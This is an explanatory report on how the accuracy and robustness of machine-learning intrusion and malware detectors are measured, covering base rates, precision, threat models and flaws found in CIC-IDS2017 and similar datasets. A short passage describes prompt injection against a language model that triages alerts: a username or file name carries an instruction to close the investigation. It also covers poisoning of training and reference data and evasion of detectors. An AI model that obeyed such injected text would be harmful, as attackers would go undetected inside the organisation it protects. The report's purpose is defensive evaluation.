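# Benchmarks and Verification Methods for the Robustness of AI-Based Security Systems

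## What AI-based security systems do and how their accuracy is measured

An AI-based security system uses machine learning to detect, sort or respond to attacks on computers and networks. Such systems inspect traffic and files and help security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's machines and investigate signs of intrusion. Vendors and researchers cite test results, such as a detector catching 99% of attacks, but a detector with that rate can still be close to useless if most of its alarms are false. A buyer or regulator relying on such a figure needs to know which rate it reports and what sort of attacker the testers assumed.

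### The phrase "cognitive security"

Some vendors have sold these systems as "cognitive security". The best-known is Watson for Cyber Security, which IBM (2016) announced in May of that year as a version of its Watson technology trained on security documents. IBM argued that conventional tools cannot process blogs, research reports and other prose, which it estimated make up 80% of the data on the internet. IBM (2017) released the product in February 2017 as part of a platform for security operations centres. By then IBM had fed Watson more than a million documents. In both announcements, IBM justified the product by saying that security teams faced over 200,000 events a day and lost more than 20,000 hours a year to false alarms. Neither announcement included a detection rate or a false-positive rate for Watson.

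Before IBM used the phrase "cognitive security", Cisco had bought a Prague company of that name, which applied artificial intelligence to threat detection (Cisco, 2013). The phrase can also mean protecting people from mass manipulation, which is how Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation used it in April 2017 in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*.

### One input through each kind of system

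A flow-based intrusion detector computes a score for each network flow and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A flow is the group of packets that share the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same protocol. For example, when an attacker's program guesses passwords for a company's remote-login server, each guess opens a connection, and a sensor on the network copies the packets. Software groups them into a flow and reduces it to numbers, such as a duration of 1.8 seconds, 14 packets out, 12 packets back and 2,900 bytes in all. These numbers leave out the content of the exchange, which encryption would usually hide anyway. The detector is a function from the numbers to a score, which engineers have fitted to past flows that somebody labelled as attacks or as harmless. An employee who mistypes a password produces a flow with almost the same numbers as an attacker's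 guess, so designers often add counts across flows, such as the number of connections one address has opened in the past minute.

Fitting a function to labelled flows is only one way to build a detector. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* divided the field into signature detection, where someone decides in advance which behaviour is undesirable and describes it, and anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still uses this division, with hybrids added, and describes the usual tradeoff. Signatures are precise on known attacks but fail on new ones, while anomaly detectors can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. A classifier fitted to labelled attacks is closer to signature detection than the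 word "learning" suggests, because its designers could only give it examples of old attacks.

A malware classifier works on files. Suppose the employee downloads a program disguised as an invoice. Before the program runs, security software on the laptop extracts features such as the system functions the program calls, the readable strings inside it, the sizes of its sections, and how random its bytes look (high randomness suggests compression or encryption). Some products also run the file on an isolated machine and record what happens. The model turns the features into a score, and the product quarantines the file if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive blocks a program that somebody needs. In some attacks, known as living off the land, the attacker brings no file and uses administrative tools already on the machine. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language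 Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) applies a classifier to commands to detect these attacks.

A language model can investigate alerts that another system has raised. Suppose a detector flags a 3 a.m. login to a cloud server. The model receives the alert as text and queries the log database to find which account logged in, where the connection came from and what ran next. It discards results that look routine and uses the rest to write another query, working back towards the point where the attacker got in. Finally, it produces a verdict that a human analyst can accept or reject.

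*SherAgent* (2026) presents a system built on this loop of querying and filtering. To find out what an investigation has to cover, the paper analysed 596 randomly chosen alerts. Most of the attack chains passed through two to four tactics (stages of an attack, such as first entry or credential theft), and some through seven. Some alerts kept recurring, which the paper took as a strong sign that someone had misidentified the original entry or failed to contain it. Watson, an early system of a similar kind, matched data about an incident against a collection of security texts.

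### From detection rate to precision

These systems produce different outputs, but each ultimately classifies something as an attack or as harmless, so the same few rates describe all of them. The detection rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of attacks that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. Testers can measure both in a laboratory because they need only events already known to be attacks or harmless.

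An analyst reviewing an alert needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision depends on the detection rate and false positive rate measured in the laboratory, and also on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks. The base rate depends on the network and its attackers, so improving the detector does not change it.

Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate. Out of N events, bN are attacks and (1 − b)N are harmless. The system therefore raises dbN alerts on attacks and f(1 − b)N alerts on harmless events. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

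precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert. Dividing true alerts by false ones gives a version that is easier to reason with:

true alerts / false alerts = (d / f) × (b / (1 − b))

Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It raises 99 alerts on attacks and 99,999 false alerts on the 9,999,900 harmless events, so only about one alert in a thousand is for a real attack. If each alert took a minute to check, the day's alerts would occupy more than 200 people for a full shift. This volume of events is plausible. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of alert rules at a company that monitors networks for its clients, reports that the company sees 1 to 10 million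 connections a day.

The second formula shows that precision is limited mainly by the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert a day. The false-positive rate, however, could fall by a factor of a thousand, and precision would rise almost in inverse proportion as long as the great majority of alerts were still false.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
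|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 50% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this argument to computer security with a medical example. If a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they consider the test's accuracy but forget how rare the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

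He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, 58% are real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that a useful one needs a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000 per event.

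In the later journal version, Axelsson's argument assumes that a security officer would tolerate one false alarm for every real one. No one had tested this in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before false alarms reach that level. He acknowledged that his base rates were guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate to be usable.

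Researchers were slow to act on the base-rate problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, reported that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. When researchers tested their models for the living-off-the-land classifier, they found far more false positives than they expected and traced the excess to the base rate.

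They chose to accept the false positives because they judged it better to have analysts sift through false alerts than to risk overlooking a real one. Any detector with an adjustable threshold can be set to produce fewer false positives, but it will then miss more attacks. Their advice is sound as long as analysts can keep up with the alerts, but they cannot keep up with 100,000 a day.

A language model might do much of the sifting, but the same arithmetic applies to its verdicts. If it receives the 100,098 alerts from the example and escalates 95% of the real attacks and 5% of the harmless events, analysts will see about 94 real attacks among some 5,000 false alarms. They will also lose five attacks that the detector had caught. The resulting precision is just under 2%, which is much better than one in a thousand but still far below Axelsson's one in two.

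### How a good figure can mislead

Plain accuracy, the share of all events that a system classifies correctly, is the least useful measure. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99%, but a device that never raises an alert would score 99.999%. *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) recommends that researchers report false positives alongside any other measures. It describes a detector with 99% accuracy and 50 false alarms a day, which the operators of a working plant would probably not use.

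Precision is the better measure, but it depends on the share of attacks in the data. Suppose testers build a dataset in which half of the events are attacks, which is convenient for training. A detector with 99% detection and 1% false positives has a precision of 99% on that dataset, but the same detector has a precision of 0.1% on the network with 10 million events. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events but warns that both can mislead if the sampling has inflated the share of attacks. It also recommends that researchers consider the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, only up to false-positive rates that are tolerable in practice. Most of the area under a full curve lies at rates where no one would run the system.

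The formulas count events, but an event may be a packet, a flow, a file or a login. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event and acknowledged that a closer study would use different units for different attacks and detectors. The choice of unit also affects the detection rate. If an attack produces ten flows and each has an independent 50% chance of raising an alert, the detector will miss the whole attack about once in a thousand times. Assuming independence is optimistic, since flows from one attack resemble each other. Still, a detector can have a modest detection rate per flow and a good one per attack, and readers can't tell which rate a test report gives unless it names the unit.

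People also disagree on what a false positive is. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raise a great many false positives, but attributed most of them to what they called benign triggers, which are alarms that are technically correct but explained by legitimate behaviour in the organisation. A backup program that copies thousands of files at night could set off such an alarm. The company in *Ruling the Unruly* uses a different definition. It counts an alert as a true positive only if the investigation led to an incident report to the client, and it reports an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded. A correct alert about a failed attack therefore usually lowers the detector's precision, whereas in a laboratory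 it would raise it.

### Threat models, evasion and poisoning

The medical comparison is limited because attackers, unlike diseases, may study the test. A detection rate measured on attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector can fall sharply once attackers have a reason to avoid it. Testers therefore need a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants, can change and can query. An attacker might have a full copy of the model (the white-box case), or might only be able to send traffic and watch what gets through (the black-box case). A result obtained under one threat model is no evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker with more access.

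*Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) distinguishes two main types of attack by their timing. In evasion, the attacker modifies the input to a finished system so that the system misclassifies it. The password-guessing program could pause between guesses or pad its packets until its flows resembled those of ordinary logins. Scott-Hayward stresses that the attacker needs no direct access to the detector, and that the consequences go beyond one missed alert because an undetected intruder can move on through the network.

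In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the system's training data, for instance by adding malicious programs labeled "benign". Before the attack had this name, Axelsson listed it as one of the problems of anomaly detection, where an attacker might gradually teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

Language models give attackers further openings because outsiders can write some of the text the models process. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker might choose a username or file name that contains an instruction to close the investigation, and the model might follow it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* addresses both this attack and the poisoning of reference documents that a model looks up while it works.

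### Three things called robustness

Scott-Hayward defines robustness as the reliable operation of a system across a range of conditions, including attacks. The definition is reasonable, but robustness in this sense is hard to test because it covers at least three abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Perturbation robustness is how well a system still detects known attacks after attackers slightly alter them to evade it. The padded password guesses are an example. To measure it, a tester takes attacks that the system detects, modifies them within the threat model's limits, and counts how many still raise an alert. Engineers usually improve it through adversarial training, which adds altered attacks with their correct labels to the training data.

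Unseen-attack detection means detecting attack families that were absent from the training data. A tester can measure it by holding back a whole family, training on the rest and then testing on the held-back family. Adversarial training does not particularly help with this. Training a model on every variant of password guessing gives it no examples of an attack such as the slow theft of files through a legitimate cloud service. Scott-Hayward strongly recommends adversarial training but concedes that strong adversarial samples do not account for unexpected events with extreme consequences. Her example is the 2017 NotPetya attack, which began with the compromise of a legitimate application and reached organisations when they updated it.

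Drift is change over time, in harmless activity or in attacks, that makes a trained model less accurate. For example, if a company adopts new video-conferencing software, traffic unlike anything in last year's data can trigger many more alerts. Axelsson observed a similar problem with hand-written rules, where new but probable traffic can set off a pattern that seemed safe to its designer. Because attacks are rare, even mild drift can greatly reduce precision. In the table above, when a detector's false-positive rate rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, its precision falls from 50% to 9%, even though it still classifies 99.99% of harmless events correctly. A test can reveal this effect only if the model is trained on older data and tested on newer data.

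A vendor who reports that a detector is "robust" may have evidence for any one of these abilities and none for the other two.

### Testing, verification and certification

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs to find failures. One failure proves that the system can fail, but a run without failures is weaker evidence that it is reliable. The lower the claimed failure rate, the more failure-free tests are needed to support it. For example, to conclude with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000, testers need to run it on about 300,000 harmless events without a false alert. A detector with a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.99999^300,000) of passing that test. The calculation assumes that the events are independent draws from the traffic of the network where the detector will work, and for most buyers they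 are not.

Verification means checking that a system has a stated property. In the strict sense, the check is a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. For example, a proof might show that changing the duration of a particular network flow by up to 10% cannot switch off the alert. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers only the defined set, so it does not rule out evasion by an attacker who can change the duration by 20% or also alter the packet sizes.

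In certification, a third party, such as an accredited laboratory or a public body, examines evidence about a product and vouches for the result. The evidence may consist of tests, proofs, or documents about how the company works. When it consists of documents, an auditor can confirm that a firm has a procedure for testing its detector without ever running the detector. Scott-Hayward calls for standardised testing with agreed datasets, threat models, techniques and metrics. As a minimum condition for accepting any AI-based security system, she would require evidence of an adversarial robustness evaluation. She also judged in 2022 that suitable benchmarks for security systems still needed more research.

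## CIC-IDS2017 and the intrusion detection datasets before it

Researchers usually test new intrusion detectors on public datasets of recorded network traffic, with each flow labeled as harmless or as a particular kind of attack. One of the most cited is the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, on which detectors often score 99% or more. The value of such a score depends on how the institute produced the traffic and the labels. Several of the faults researchers have since found in CIC-IDS2017 resemble those of the older datasets the institute wanted to replace.

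### The DARPA evaluations and KDD Cup 99

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors developed with funding from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. To score them, the laboratory needed traffic in which it knew every attack. On a real network, no one can know the intention behind every connection, as the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) explained. The laboratory therefore simulated a medium-sized US Air Force base on a closed network, using proprietary generators to produce the traffic and injecting the attacks by hand. The organisers of a 1999 data-mining contest then turned the 1998 packets into a table of connections, which became KDD Cup 99.

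McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, called the evaluation a monumental undertaking but thought that some of its methods were questionable and might have biased the results. He also complained that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated their test data. If nobody has compared the simulated harmless traffic with real harmless traffic, a low false-positive rate on the simulation is no evidence of a low rate at an actual air base. The simulated background turned out to be cleaner and more predictable than real traffic, and the simulation had left traces that a detector could use to recognise attacks.

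KDD Cup 99 also contained so many duplicate records that a model could score well by getting the most common ones right. Tavallaee and colleagues criticised the dataset in 2009 and published NSL-KDD, a smaller version without the duplicates. But NSL-KDD still consists of simulated traffic from 1998, so Flood, Engelen and colleagues left both datasets out of their audit of seven newer network intrusion detection system (NIDS) datasets, *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (2024). Other researchers kept using NSL-KDD. *Reproducing Random Forest Efficacy in Detecting Port Scanning* (2023), for example, set out to reproduce work on port scans, including some by researchers who had used the dataset.

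### How the institute made CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick examined eleven datasets published since 1998 and judged most of them out of date and unreliable. It then built a small network and recorded its traffic from 9 a.m. on Monday 3 July 2017 to 5 p.m. on Friday 7 July. The institute lists twelve victim machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Mac OS, plus a firewall and a name server; Flood and colleagues count 14 hosts. Software imitated 25 users browsing the web, transferring files, logging in remotely and sending email.

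Monday had no attacks. On Tuesday an attacking machine ran Patator, a password-guessing tool, for an hour against a file-transfer (FTP) service and another hour against a remote-login (SSH) service. On Wednesday the attackers ran four denial-of-service tools, which try to overwhelm a web server, for between 13 and 23 minutes each. That afternoon they exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that leaks a server's memory. On Thursday they attacked a web application, then "infiltrated" a Windows Vista machine through a malicious download and used it to scan the other clients. On Friday they ran a botnet (a set of infected machines under remote control), a long series of port scans, and a distributed denial-of-service attack from three computers at once.

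The institute ran the recorded packets through its own program, CICFlowMeter, which grouped them into about 2.8 million flows and computed more than 80 features for each. It labelled each flow between an attacker and a victim with the name of the attack scheduled at that time. The dataset has 15 classes, 14 of them attacks.

Researchers who use the data typically shuffle the flows and set some aside for testing. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025), for example, holds back 20% and keeps the same mix of classes in both parts. The flows are not independent, so this procedure is unsound. Patator produced nearly 8,000 flows in its hour-long attack on the FTP service. A random 75/25 split puts about 6,000 of them in the training data and 2,000 in the test data, all from one tool attacking one target on one morning. A model that has only memorised the training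 flows will recognise the test flows too. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) warn in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 datasets, that a split that ignores time can inflate scores in this way.

The base rate is also unrealistically high, with attacks making up about 20% of the original flows. The detector from the earlier example, which had 0.1% precision, would have about 96% precision on CIC-IDS2017.

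The scores are also not all based on the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class counts in published studies with those in the original files and found that no two sets of counts agreed. Some researchers had merged classes and then discarded part of the merged class, while others had left classes out. *Reproducing Random Forest Efficacy in Detecting Port Scanning* reports that the port-scan studies using CIC-IDS2017 did not state which of its eight files they had trained on.

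### Errors in the flows and the labels

For some years most users assumed the dataset was correct. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter and found an error in how the program decided that a connection was over. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has nothing more to send, and a normal connection ends only when both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN and recorded the packets that followed, usually an acknowledgement and the other side's FIN, as a separate flow with the same label as the original connection.

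These leftovers, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset. Repairing the error reduced the FTP password-guessing class from 7,934 flows to 3,984, so roughly half of the flows in that class had been the tail ends of other attacks. CICFlowMeter also ignored the RST packet, which resets a connection, and in some cases it swapped the source and destination of a flow. Because the labels depended on direction, some attack flows were labeled benign.

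Labelling by address and clock caused a different kind of error, since it took no account of what a flow contained. When the infected machines tried to reach the botnet's master, the master rejected two attempts out of three, yet the institute labelled the rejected attempts as botnet traffic. Most flows in two of the web-attack classes carried no data from the attacker at all. Engelen and colleagues gave such flows a new label, "Attempted". A class-by-class subtraction puts about 9,100 flows in this category. (Their own table gives 447,362, but the benign class shrank by exactly that number when they repaired the appendices, so the entry is probably a slip.)

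The DoS Hulk attack did not work as intended. It is supposed to make a web server hold connections open for about two minutes, but the version the institute ran sent the server requests to close each connection. DoS Hulk is the largest attack class in the original release, with 230,124 flows. Altogether, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original traffic records.

They then trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees, on the original and the corrected data, with 25% held back for testing. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

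F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Web script injection (XSS) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Web database injection (SQL) | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
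| All classes, weighted by size | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The overall score is 0.99 both before and after the correction. Botnet flows make up only 0.07% of the original data, so a detector could miss every one of them and lose only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The institute had published only the overall score, which could not have revealed the problem. The scores for the smallest classes are unreliable in both versions. The corrected data leave three database injections for testing, and the forest missed all three.

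Part of the improvement for botnets comes from Engelen and colleagues counting the "Attempted" flows as benign in this experiment, so the forest no longer had to detect them. They argue that a detector which judges each flow on its own cannot tell an empty connection from a harmless failure. But a security team would want to know that one of its computers keeps trying to contact a botnet's control server, even if the server never responds. A separate label is better than counting these flows as benign or malicious by default, because it lets users of the data choose how to treat them.

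Engelen and colleagues also examined which features the forest relied on. It had learned to tell appendices of different attacks apart by features such as header length and the number of packets sent, which reflected how the attack tools worked and were unrelated to the harm the attacks do. It had identified botnet traffic by RST packets, that is, by the rejected connections. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A model that relies on a shortcut can score very well on test data containing the same accidental pattern, but will fail without it. After the correction, the forest began to identify Slowhttptest, a tool that sends a web request in slow fragments, by the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look for.

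Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined CIC-IDS2017 and its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They reported many previously undocumented mistakes in how the creators had carried out the attacks, computed the features, documented the data and assigned the labels, and concluded that these errors undermine the results of many publications. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found packets out of order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the institute had not labelled correctly. Their work is a useful independent check on the other critiques, which Engelen co-wrote.

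The Infiltration class shows how large a labelling gap could be. According to the institute's timetable, the compromised Vista machine scanned all the other clients on Thursday afternoon. This should have produced thousands of flows, but the original class contains 36. Most of the scan was probably labelled benign. If a detector caught it, those correct alerts would then have been counted as false positives.

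### Six design smells

Correct labels do not guarantee that the recorded attacks are varied enough to test a detector. Flood and colleagues examined attack variety in seven datasets: CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, their predecessor ISCX 2012, UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT, Bot-IoT and CTU-13. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has the same basic design as CIC-IDS2017 but uses 500 hosts. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, mixes harmless traffic from a practice network with attacks from a commercial hardware generator. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes how UNSW-NB15's makers computed many of its features with Argus instead of CICFlowMeter, so the dataset does not share CICFlowMeter's faults.

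Flood and colleagues grouped the flows of each attack class by port and by the number of bytes in each direction. They took an example from each group, found it in the raw packets and worked out what had produced it. They did this for more than 65 classes and found six recurring problems, which they called "design smells". The word "smell" comes from software engineering, where it means a sign of possibly bad design that needs investigation. They also devised measures that a researcher can compute mostly from the flow table, without weeks of reading packets.

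*Poor data diversity* means that an attack class consists of near-copies. Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 hit the same web page, the default page of an Apache server. As a result, 97% of their flows had a reply size within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a value that never occurs in the benign traffic. To measure diversity, Flood and colleagues sorted each class into clusters, drew about 100 pairs of flows from each cluster, and scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The average, weighted by cluster size, was 0.99 for the port scans in CIC-IDS2017 and 0.98 for DoS Hulk.

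*Traffic collapse* is an extreme form of the same problem, in which a configuration mistake leaves almost nothing to learn from. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the makers directed FTP password guessing at a closed port, so the target refused every attempt in the same way and no guessing took place. Flood and colleagues measured this smell by the share of pairs in a cluster with a similarity above 0.95, and reported the worst cluster. The closed-port class scored 1.0.

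*Highly dependent features* identify an attack for reasons unrelated to how it works. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one, and operating systems start the counter at different numbers. In UNSW-NB15 the machines under attack ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines receiving harmless traffic, so the counter gives the attacks away. Together with the protocol, it separates attacks from benign flows with 98% accuracy. The measure for a class C is the best score that a random forest can reach with a single feature:

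HDF(C) = max over features i of F1(random forest trained on feature i alone)

A dataset has *unclear ground truth* when nobody can say why its makers labelled certain traffic as an attack. The "Generic" class of UNSW-NB15 is defined as attacks on block ciphers, a kind of encryption, but it consists mainly of DNS lookups, the routine queries that turn a website's name into an address. Flood and colleagues listed 14 port numbers used by common background services and computed the share of each class that went to them, which was 98% for Generic.

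*Wrong labels* contradict what a flow plainly does. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the makers labelled whole stages of the infiltration attack as benign and copied some benign flows into the attack class. The measure compares each flow with its four nearest neighbours and counts it as suspect if at least two of them have a different label. It flagged 65% of the infiltration class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 81% of the one in CIC-IDS2017.

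*Artificial diversity* is variation caused by network problems. Ordinary networks rarely retransmit more than 3% of TCP packets, but the rate exceeds 15% in CIC-IDS2017 and 34% in Bot-IoT. Flood and colleagues had to go back to the packets to measure it. This smell can hide the others because irregular flows keep a detector from scoring 100%, and 99.7% looks more like success on a difficult task. For example, 72.7% of the Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS2017 have the same total length of packets sent, 7,920, and this share rises to 100% after correction.

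In the audit's one-feature test, eleven of the twelve attack classes in CIC-IDS2017 that were large enough to score had an F1 of 0.91 or higher. Flood and colleagues found few connections between the highest-scoring features and the attacks' behaviour, although some attacks, such as floods of requests, might really have one telling feature. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial window size, a number that a computer announces when it opens a connection, identified DoS Hulk almost perfectly. But in CIC-IDS2017, which contains the same attack and feature, a forest trained on that number classified no Hulk flows correctly.

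Such a shortcut also makes evasion easier. For the web attack in ISCX 2012, a simple forest classifier reached a near-perfect score by relying mainly on the number of bytes sent in each direction. Small, unguided changes to those two counts soon lowered its F1 without changing what the attack did.

The measures are rough. When Flood and colleagues tested them on CTU-13, which they had not looked at while designing them, the port list wrongly flagged about 20% of the traffic because the botnets in CTU-13 actually abuse DNS. The measures still distinguish these datasets from other data. In a collection of mostly real tabular datasets for anomaly detection, from fields such as medicine and satellite imaging, they flagged problems about a third as often as in these datasets.

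### Four published results, run again

Smells matter to a buyer only if they change conclusions about particular detectors. Flood and colleagues therefore repeated four published experiments.

LUCID, by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, detects denial-of-service attacks with a convolutional neural network. The network's input is a grid of ten features from each of the first packets in a flow, so ten packets give 100 numbers. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on only three features: total TCP size, total packet size and duration.

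On CIC-IDS2017, both models had an accuracy of 0.997. LUCID detected 99.88% of the attacks and the forest 99.85%, while the forest correctly classified 99.6% of benign traffic and LUCID 99.53%. Most of the errors were on failed attempts to open a connection, and once Flood and colleagues removed those, the forest made no errors. LUCID may still be the better detector on varied traffic, but these results don't show that, because three numbers are enough to do equally well on this test.

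AJSMA, an attack by Sheatsley and colleagues, uses a neural network's gradients, which indicate how the output responds to each input, to choose which features of a malicious flow to change so that the network classifies it as benign. It respects constraints on which combinations of features are valid. Flood and colleagues tried a much cruder attack on UNSW-NB15. They rewrote every attack flow to use the UDP protocol and gave it the time-to-live values of benign traffic.

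| Target of the attack | Success of AJSMA | Success of the crude change |
|---|---|---|
| The network whose gradients AJSMA used | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Other neural networks | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| A decision tree | 0.166 | 1.000 |

Flood and colleagues could not copy the original evaluation exactly, because their change needs no gradients, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The result is weak evidence about real attackers, because an exploit that depends on a TCP connection will not work over UDP just because someone has edited a row in a table. Researchers describe this as the difference between feature space, the numbers a model takes as input, and problem space, the packets an attacker has to send. The re-run allowed such conversions because the original experiment did. The re-run shows that UNSW-NB15 cannot be used to rank evasion methods, since a trivial one already has a perfect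 score.

Singla and colleagues tried to build a detector that could learn a new kind of attack from very few examples. They trained a network on eight attack classes of UNSW-NB15 and gave it 100 flows from a dataset containing the ninth. They used adversarial domain adaptation, in which a second network is trained to identify which dataset each flow came from, and the first is trained to represent flows in a way that prevents this, so that what it learned from one dataset transfers to the other. The experiment assumes that the ninth class differs from the others, but the three most common combinations of packet counts in the Exploits class also account for 40% of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes.

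Using Exploits as the new class, Flood and colleagues first reproduced the method's advantage over an ordinary network, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.82. They then removed flows that occurred in several classes, along with the suspicious time-to-live and timing features. The advantage fell from 6 percentage points to 1.5 (0.835 against 0.82). When they trained the ordinary network on the cleaned data for 1,000 rounds instead of 60, its accuracy rose to 0.844, higher than that of the more elaborate method. The longer training also raised its accuracy on the unmodified data to 0.848, so about half of the original advantage was due to an undertrained baseline. The clean-up removed too many Shellcode and Reconnaissance flows for either to serve as the new class, so the result is based on Exploits alone.

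The evidence on CADE, a drift detector by Yang and colleagues, is more mixed. CADE learns how far a new flow lies from familiar classes. Yang and colleagues tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by training on two attacks and treating a third as new, and they kept the time of day as a feature. Each attack in the dataset ran within a short period, so the time alone could reveal a new attack. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without timestamps, on the original data and on a corrected version by Liu and colleagues, and reported F1 scores.

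| New attack | Original, with timestamps | Original, without | Corrected, with | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Removing timestamps from the original data severely degrades CADE's performance on all three attacks. On the corrected data, performance is severely degraded only for SSH password guessing, and CADE detects DoS Hulk and Infiltration almost perfectly with or without timestamps. Flood and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that performance is severely degraded everywhere except in the original set-up. One plausible explanation is that wrong labels had made Infiltration hard to recognise and the timestamps had concealed this. The table supports the charge that the original experiment was unsound, but not the stronger claim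 that CADE works only by using timestamps.

Many other papers trusted their data as these four did. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers published between 2015 and 2023, mostly at leading security conferences. In their judgement, 33 accepted the datasets' labels without question and three more did so in part. None of the papers' authors appeared to realise that some of the "attacks" in their data had failed. Flood and colleagues inferred most of these assumptions from the papers' methods, so individual verdicts may be unfair, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute.

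### What can be said for the datasets

Researchers keep using these datasets largely because better ones are so difficult to make. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, owners of real traffic can seldom share it because it contains addresses and the contents of messages, and anonymising it removes much of what a detector might need. They add that labelling the traffic is even harder, because experts disagree about what they see, detection tools give conflicting results, and even an infected computer sends plenty of harmless traffic. In later slides for the Software Engineering Institute, McHugh accepted that real data is difficult to label, but noted that artificial data has problems too.

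The Canadian institute also deserves credit for publishing its raw packets and attack timetable. Engelen and colleagues chose to examine CIC-IDS2017 partly because this openness made it possible. Outsiders can't check for mistakes in this way when a vendor tests its product on private traffic.

Flood and colleagues stress that a smell does not invalidate a result. For example, a timestamp can be a sensible feature where traffic follows a daily pattern, and research on hidden communication channels or on recognising operating systems can use CIC-IDS2017 with little risk. They add that simulation has advantages, such as repeatability and complete knowledge of what happened, though they think the current datasets do not use them.

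These are reasons to keep the datasets, but they do little to support a vendor who advertises a 99% score. Such a score shows that the detector can separate a few scripted attacks from one week of imitation office traffic, which a single feature is often enough to do. A poor score would be more informative, because a detector that misses thousands of near-identical requests for one web page is unlikely to catch more varied attacks. A buyer could therefore reasonably use CIC-IDS2017 to rule products out.

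### The corrected releases

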